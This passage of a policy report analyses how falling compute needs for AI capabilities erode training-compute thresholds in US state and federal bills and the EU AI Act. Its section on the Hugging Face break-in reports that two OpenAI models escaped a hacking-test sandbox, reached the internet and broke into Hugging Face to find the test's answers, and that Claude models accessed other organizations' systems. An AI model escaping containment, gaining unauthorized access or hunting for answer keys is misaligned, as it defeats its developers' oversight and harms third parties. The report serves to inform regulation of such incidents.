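For a long time 3 was the standard figure, but it comes from a formula in which methods improve only with time, as if every developer had equally good methods on any given date. In practice, some developers have better algorithms and data than others, and efficiency may be correlated with the size of the run. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. One of the study's researchers concedes that this is "potentially quite a devastating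 rebuttal" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The essay also gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, calculated with updated data. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

A 20,000-fold gain should be traceable to individual techniques. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small modern transformer, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Relative to an LSTM, an older recurrent network, the separate savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9 because they partly overlap.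 Even after adding published estimates for techniques they had not tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small runs.

They found much of the remainder by varying the size of the training run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the 2023 level, the trend gives a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers.

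A further factor of 3.7 came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues, whose scaling laws guided developers from 2020, had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that the number of training tokens should grow as fast as the number of parameters. All the techniques whose benefit does not depend on scale together added a factor of only 2.6. Multiplying all these factors gives a total reduction of roughly 3,400 times, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that reduction.

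These figures depend on extrapolating the researchers' trend lines by about five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Over that range, a small error in a slope produces a very large error in the result. An earlier version, extended to 10^23 FLOP, gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is stronger than the evidence for how large it is at the frontier.

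If the finding holds, people with little compute have benefited much less from better methods than the headline rates suggest. For runs of about 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade may have been only twentyfold, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips under Moore's law. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about dangerous models trained at home. It is less reassuring for someone designing a cap at 10^24 FLOP, which is almost a hundred times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the full gain. Developers under such a cap would already benefit from transformers and Chinchilla's ratio of training data to parameters.

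A constant g in the erosion formula would also overstate the erosion if new methods save a smaller factor of compute on smaller runs. For example, a method that cuts compute tenfold on a run of 10^26 operations may cut it only fivefold on a run of 10^24. As the compute needed for a capability falls, later improvements of this kind would reduce it by smaller factors.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The efficiency gain of ever larger sparse transformers grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about twofold when measured against ordinary transformers. A regulator estimating how much less compute today's capabilities will take next year needs the gain over today's methods,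 and a long trend measured from the methods of 2012 may be a poor guide to that.

### Measuring abilities instead of loss

Loss measures the result of pre-training, but much recent improvement has come afterwards, particularly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. To include those gains, researchers have to track the compute needed to reach a fixed score on tests of ability, called benchmarks. Few benchmarks stay useful for long, because good models soon get nearly everything right.

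Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining many benchmarks into one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the score rises along an S-shaped curve as the model improves. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. Epoch AI's regularly updated Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

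To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed that

S = k × ln(C) + b

where S is a model's capability, C its training compute, k the benefit of more compute and b the quality of its methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The yearly saving in compute is therefore

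g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which depends on only twelve models. The Llama 2 models alone give a g of about 4, the Llama 3.1 models alone give about 20, and the full range across the three generations is 1 to 50. Following the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models raises the central estimate to 9. The calculation also assumes that g does not depend on scale, because there isn't enough data to test whether it does.

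Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. For each score, Scher found the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and drew a line through those models. The scores came from an index of ten benchmarks run by the company Artificial Analysis, and the compute estimates came mostly from Epoch AI. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median line showed the compute needed for a given score falling by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the scores with more data gave a factor of 57, which Scher rounded to 60.

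The individual lines range from about 2 times a year for one score to about 30,000 for another, partly because a single inefficient model can start a line too high. xAI used a great deal of compute for Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released a similarly capable model that had probably needed far less. That gap is too large to be explained by a week of improvement in training methods. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and another large model, Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both and still got 16 for the median and 44 for the weighted average, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

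The estimate is also uncertain because newer developers may tune their models to the benchmarks, and because some test questions leak into training data. Many of the later models also reason at length before they answer, which saves training compute partly by using more inference compute. Scher's own check compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A small Qwen3 model released in 2025 outperformed the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That corresponds to a g of around 40, but the newer model wrote so many more tokens that it cost more to run. Taking all this into account, Scher settled on 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

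Epoch AI's essay reviews the available estimates and puts g at 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. One of its simpler comparisons is between GPT-3 (2020) and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b (2025), two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute. The newer model does far better on a broad multiple-choice exam, and the size of the improvement suggests a g of 2 to 5. The essay also notes that a g of 10 looks strange over a longer period. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, which would make DeepSeek's methods about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not very different. The essay suggests that most of the gain came from better training data rather than better algorithms.

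| Source | Models | What is held fixed | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 230 language models, up to 2023 | Loss after pre-training | 3× (1.5–64×) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small runs, extrapolated to 2023 scale | Loss after pre-training | 2.1× |
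| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, distilled ones excluded | Combined score on many benchmarks | 6× (1–50×) |
| Scher | Models from 2023–2025, distilled ones included | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | 20× (2–200×); measured 16× or 60× |
| Epoch AI | Review of earlier estimates | Capability after all stages of training | 10× (2–50×) |

### Which estimate applies to a cap

Three of the lower figures are close to one another, but their agreement is weak evidence about the compute needed to train a model today. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, lists them: the 3 from the 2024 study, a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another 3 that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling price of running open models. The first covers pre-training up to 2023, and the last concerns the cost of using models, not of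 training them.

Scher's distinction between catching up and advancing the frontier is more useful. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible, may have read how others reached it, and can train on the outputs of a stronger model, which a developer at the frontier cannot do. Ho and colleagues excluded such distilled models because the weaker model's compute total omits the compute spent on the stronger one. Scher considered the exclusion unprincipled for measuring catch-up, since developers will keep using existing models to train new ones.

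The two estimates suit different caps. When a government wants to keep an existing capability from more developers, Scher's figure of 20 is a reasonable guide, because those developers can use models that already have the capability to train their own. A worldwide prohibition aims to prevent a capability that nobody has yet reached. If the cap holds, developers have no stronger model to learn from and have to find better methods and data. The estimate of 6 fits that case better, though its range is so wide that a cautious government could hardly rule out 20.

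Frontier progress is also harder to observe, because measuring it directly would require training an enormous model with old methods and testing how good it was, which no developer has reason to do.

### How the gains spread

Developers have published many of the most valuable methods. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind researchers described Chinchilla's ratio of model size to training data in 2022. Anyone with enough chips could therefore use the two changes behind 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. Sparse models, worth perhaps another factor of two, are also public. Data selection has also spread through publication. The DataComp-LM project released a filtered training set in 2024 and reported a tenfold saving in compute, although most earlier web datasets had been within a factor of three of one another.

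In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, which was trained with reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its weights and training recipe. According to an estimate cited in Epoch AI's essay, the early reasoning models did as well on certain science and mathematics tests as conventional models trained with about ten times the compute.

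DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025 that built on these methods, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about one twenty-sixth of 10^26. It scores 144.7 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, compared with 142.3 for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier. Scher predicted that a year later someone would match DeepSeek's model with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the commenter who had questioned the method predicted 3 × 10^23. Although they disagreed about the method, both forecasts imply a more than tenfold reduction in compute in a year.

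Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long they took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For general capability, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average gap of about four months, also based on Epoch AI's data.

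At g = 10, better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.8 in 93 days, so these lags should not be read as savings in compute. A developer who catches up in that time has either used about half as much compute as the leader or had other help, such as distillation. For a regulator, though, the release of the weights may matter more than the compute used to produce them. Anyone who downloads a model gets its capability without training anything, and a cap on new training runs cannot remove that capability.

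### Signs of acceleration

The estimates so far describe the past, and progress seems to have sped up. The best score on the Capabilities Index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the previous two years. Ho and colleagues found the same break, but their method also detected acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. A later report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of faster progress in three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. These three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

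The closest look inside a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

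METR based this on Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. Scores on that version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that either the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or other companies had tuned theirs more closely to the benchmarks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

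*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute was not the reason. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions also suggest that the leading companies now keep some of their most valuable methods secret, which would slow the spread of those methods.

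Doubling the pace of efficiency gains squares g, because one year then brings what used to take two. A yearly factor of 3 becomes 9, and a factor of 10 becomes 100. If the pace instead rises by METR's lower figure of 1.4 times, the same factors become about 4.7 and 25. These calculations assume that methods and data sped up as much as the scores did. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, at one company, over a single year, so the results illustrate how sensitive a compute cap is to acceleration and are not new estimates of g.

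### Whether better methods need more compute

Defenders of compute limits have a serious argument that the limits would erode more slowly once the largest training runs stopped growing. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If the biggest efficiency gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, much of the measured progress came from applying a few ideas in ever larger runs. Today's frontier models already have those gains. Reaching the same capabilities with less compute requires new ideas, which may arrive more slowly than the historical rate suggests.

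New ideas may also be harder to recognize without large training runs. Small tests may miss a method that works only at scale. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have achieved little. Other methods succeed in small tests but fail later. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect that limits on compute, whether from chip shortages, energy or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

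Better data weakens this argument. A developer can improve a training set, or write better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, without a larger training run, and AI companies now spend billions of dollars on this. Epoch AI notes in its essay that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely cause than scale-dependent algorithms. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

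Anthropic still had plenty of chips for experiments, however, so METR's finding is little evidence of what would happen if compute were scarce. A cap on the size of single runs would leave smaller experiments unlimited, so it would not create that scarcity. It would prevent only the tests that need a run above the cap, and its effect on research would depend on how many important discoveries need such a run.

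## The 10^26 threshold in American law and the models that fell below it

American laws that set a training-compute threshold put it at 10^26 FLOP and use it to determine which developers must publish safety plans and report accidents. None of them forbids large training runs, nor does any other American law. The Biden administration chose the number in October 2023, and it has not changed since. If efficiency has improved even threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP then would take about 3 × 10^24 now.

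### From a federal order to state law

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The word "integer" closed a loophole, since chips can do some of the work in whole numbers. The companies also had to describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft and report the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

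No model on the market had reached the 10^26 threshold at the time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then the leading model, used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the order concerned models that companies might build next. The 10^26 threshold was provisional and applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, which the order required it to keep up to date. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished a rule.

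By then the number had spread to state bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of laws on the most advanced AI, traces their high compute thresholds to Biden's order. California's legislature used 10^26 in SB 1047, along with a training cost of more than $100 million. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

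New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to the Californian law. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 a few months later. In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, again with 10^26. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the four:

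| Measure | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | All; more duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Optional | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | All; more duties for large developers | 72 hours | Optional | $3 million for a repeat violation |
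| SB 315 (Illinois) | All; more duties for large developers | 72 hours | Required for large developers | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Those with over $50 million in revenue; more duties for large developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Every six months for large developers | $1 million per violation per day |

The duties are otherwise similar. A developer must publish a report on the intended uses and restrictions of each new model above the threshold, before or when it releases the model. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. SB 53, SB 315 and the federal draft also protect employees who report violations,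 but the RAISE Act does not.

The state laws mostly impose the kind of inexpensive duties that Heim and Koessler recommended for a compute threshold used as a filter. The federal draft is more demanding because it requires audits. It would also bar states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This would probably affect California's, New York's and Illinois's laws most.

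### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one already public and the other unreleased, got out of the isolated environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for an August hearing, quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Anthropic then looked through its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organizations' systems.

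California's SB 53 was meant to ensure that the government learned of dangerous behaviour by advanced models. But *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

The explanation is in the law's definitions. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

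1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

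Losing control of a model therefore requires a report under the third item only if someone is hurt, and nobody reported an injury from the Hugging Face break-in. The second item applies only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or if there is a billion dollars in damage.

The fourth item comes closest to covering the episode. The models defeated OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not escape. But finding a way out of a closed environment is not obviously deception of the developer, and the state would also have had to find that the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator who wanted a report could have argued for one on this ground, though the state's narrower reading is at least a natural one.

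The compute threshold had little to do with this result, because the definition of an incident would have excluded the break-in even if both models had used far more than 10^26 operations. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 or 10^24 would not have changed the result either. Critics who cite the case as a failure of compute thresholds are therefore wrong to blame the threshold rather than the definition.

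SB 1047 would instead have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed that bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI would define such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That definition closely fits the break-in and does not require anyone to have been injured.

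The federal proposals also drop the injury requirement. In July Obernolte introduced a fuller bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident without further conditions. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in if the models had used more than 10^26 operations. Without an injury requirement, whether a developer must report an escape depends mainly on the compute threshold.

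This is a serious problem for SB 53 because the law exists largely to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as an attempt to learn about AI risks so that later policy can be better informed. Near misses are useful evidence, as they are in aviation, but SB 53 allows developers to keep most of them to themselves.

### Strong models below the line

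On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many considerably less. The models below that figure included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training, which SB 53 also counts.

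McCandlish's statement accompanied a research page by another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a curve of Anthropic's pre-training loss over time, in response to a similar curve from OpenAI. He did so to discuss loss as a measure for deciding when companies should slow down. Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish gave a compute total for any individual model or explained how Anthropic counts compute.

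The missing counting method could matter for models near the threshold. SB 53 includes the original training run and the developer's later modifications of the model, but it has no explicit rule on whether a small model trained on a large model's outputs must also count the large model's compute. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, because the model uses a lot of compute attempting tasks before the developer can use those attempts to improve it. Leaving out the attempts could make the total much lower.

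Outsiders can only guess which models McCandlish meant. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from chip supplies and prices, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26, probably along with Opus 5.5, and with Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, being below it. Nesov had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26. If they were below 10^26, a careful and well-informed outsider had overestimated their compute by at least a factor of three and put several models on the wrong side of a legal threshold. By comparison, American officials in the 1980s usually claimed to know Soviet yields to within a factor of two.

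If Nesov's guesses are right, SB 53 would still cover Anthropic, because training a single model above 10^26 makes a company a "frontier developer" and Fable would qualify. But several of the law's duties depend on the compute used to train each model. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for an Opus model below the threshold. If such a model escaped and somebody was hurt, the escape would not count as a critical safety incident, because the definition covers only models above 10^26. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but a less careful developer could legally publish nothing about a model below the threshold.

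The 10^26 threshold may not have failed completely as a filter. It needs to catch the strongest models, and the very strongest Claude models may still be above it. But it is now less safe to assume that a model below the threshold is well behind the frontier. Better training methods are also reducing the compute needed to match the models above it. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that improvements available since then are worth about a factor of three. If so, Anthropic could now train an equally good model with about 10^26 FLOP, right at the threshold.

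### The proposal to lower the line to 10^25

Anthropic had already suggested a lower number. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules for developers that meet two conditions:

- They develop models that require more than 10^25 training FLOP.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

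These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, engage independent evaluators and maintain a security programme. A government agency would review the conditions at least annually. Anthropic adds that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the bill on X, asking whether 10^25 was still the frontier and warning that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in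 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundred times below the compute used for leading models, roughly 10^27. The rules would therefore cover developers of much weaker models, and rich companies could absorb the cost more easily than smaller rivals.

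Sacks is right that training a model with 10^25 operations no longer requires a giant company. Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed need about 5.6 million chip-hours for such a run, which costs about $11 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A threshold of 10^25 on its own would cover many start-ups.

But the framework's second condition excludes most of them. A start-up with $30 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million would have no duties under the framework, however large its training runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies that meet both conditions. If the bill requires both conditions, as Cimino's description suggests, Sacks is wrong about whom it would currently affect.

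The objection is partly right because it says "eventually." Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation but not for growth in the AI industry, so more companies will pass $500 million as the market expands. A company that has just passed it would have to do the same reporting and evaluations as competitors many times its size, and the cost would burden it more. Congress could address this by raising the financial threshold or phasing in the duties, without changing the 10^25 compute threshold.

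The financial condition also leaves a gap in coverage that Sacks does not mention. A well-funded laboratory could spend $900 million a year on research, sell almost nothing and train a model with 10^27 operations without being covered. SB 53 avoids this gap because its basic duties apply to anyone above 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue.

McCandlish's disclosure came four days after Sacks's second attack and weakens the comparison with 10^27. Sacks may well be right about the largest runs (Nesov expects Anthropic's next big one, planned for January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27). But a threshold based on the largest runs would miss Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of that compute. A threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the present one, would cover any of them that used more than that.

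Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25, would still not restore what 10^26 meant in 2023. Even at the slow rate of threefold a year, the present equivalent is about 3 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^24, would fall below both thresholds. Anthropic's proposal, written a month before the Hugging Face break-in, would also have done little about it because, like California's law, it makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

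### Who can change the number

Biden's order let the Commerce Department revise the threshold, and SB 1047 would have let a California agency set it from 2027. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, to keep the law "responsive to technological advancements", according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature removed that power before passing the bill. It made other concessions to opponents at the same stage, and the committee's September analysis lists a higher revenue threshold and the removal of mandatory audits that would have started in 2030.

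The final law has a weaker arrangement. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first should cover models at the frontier of AI development. In making its recommendations, the department must take into account:

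- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with a federal definition as far as this is consistent with the law's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply to them
- how simple it is to decide who is covered
- whether people outside the company can verify the answer

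A compute threshold meets the last three criteria better than a test of capabilities does, because a developer knows its planned FLOP in advance. McCandlish's disclosure makes the verification criterion look harder to satisfy, since outsiders misjudged the compute of some of the most closely watched models. An inspector with access to company records would estimate it more accurately.

The goal of covering models "at the frontier" is also unclear. The department could reasonably recommend raising the number if it wants to cover only the leaders, since the largest training runs are growing. It could also reasonably recommend lowering the number because strong models are appearing below 10^26, or suggest adding a second test that covers capable models regardless of their compute.

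Recommendations alone don't change California's threshold, which stays at 10^26 until the legislature passes another law. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the first recommendations are due. In that year the compute needed for a given capability might fall by a factor of three, or of ten. Lawmakers can act faster with an urgency bill, but that needs a two-thirds majority. Leaving the decision with them makes corrections slow, but there is a respectable argument for it, because changing the threshold changes who has to obey the law, and companies can reasonably want elected representatives to decide that.

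In Congress, the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act copied California's approach, with annual recommendations from 2028. The *FRONTIER Act* would instead let a new under secretary of commerce raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The under secretary would have to aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are the main reason a dangerous model might need less than 10^26 operations, but only a new act of Congress could lower the threshold to include such a model. If the bill passes as it stands, the instruction to align with federal definitions could also move California toward a threshold that can only rise.

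California's own review of its AI laws suggests moving away from the 10^26 threshold. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with four outside experts and released it in November 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also proposes broader incident reporting and powers to cap AI self-improvement and order an emergency shutdown. The shutdown power revives the most contentious idea in SB 1047.

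If the baseline standards apply to every company, a developer cannot avoid them by training more efficiently. Compute could still help decide how much testing a model needs. But Sacks's complaint about small companies applies more strongly to this plan than to Anthropic's, because a start-up would have to meet the standards from the beginning. The burden depends on what the state requires, and the legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations.

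## The European Union's 10^25 presumption: a threshold that can be rebutted and amended

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Like the American statutes, it uses the number as a filter, but compute creates only a presumption about a model's abilities, which the developer or the regulator can challenge. The European Commission can also change the number without a new law.

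### What happens above and below the line

The Act places some duties on every developer of a general-purpose AI model, and heavier ones on developers of models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition is relative, a model as good as GPT-4 met it in 2023 but would not meet it now that so many models are better.

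The Act uses training compute as a shortcut because comparing every new model with the best existing ones takes work. Under *Article 51*, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

The developer can contest the classification under the European Commission's *Article 52* by arguing, along with the notification, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the classification stands, so the developer bears the burden of proof. The Commission's 2025 guidelines require the argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general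 purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). That seems to rule out arguing that a very capable model presents no systemic risk because it has few users.

Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research arm, estimate that a developer knows its model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before pre-training begins. The two-week deadline therefore falls within about a week before or after the start of training, when there is no finished model to test. A developer contesting the classification at that point can offer only a forecast of the model's capabilities.

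Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can also belong to the class. A developer whose own tests show high-impact capabilities has to notify the Commission however much compute it used, because the presumption is only one way to establish those capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The Commission says it can consider evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, how far it can scale and its access to tools. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

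DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp outscored OpenAI's o1 but was trained with well under 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption does not cover it. The Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk if the evidence supported that, a power California's SB 53 does not provide. Designation is slower than the presumption because officials must first notice the model and then make the case for designating it.

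### The power to change the number

Under Article 51(3), the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission writes delegated acts itself, and they take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states block them. The article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that might call for a change. The Commission has said it could adjust the value, introduce additional thresholds, or both.

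The Commission may raise or lower the threshold, and the article does not specify which it should do. Better algorithms, one of the article's two examples, are a reason to lower it. The other example, better hardware, brings more developers above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the regulator wants to concentrate on the leading developers. The American *FRONTIER Act* would allow only increases.

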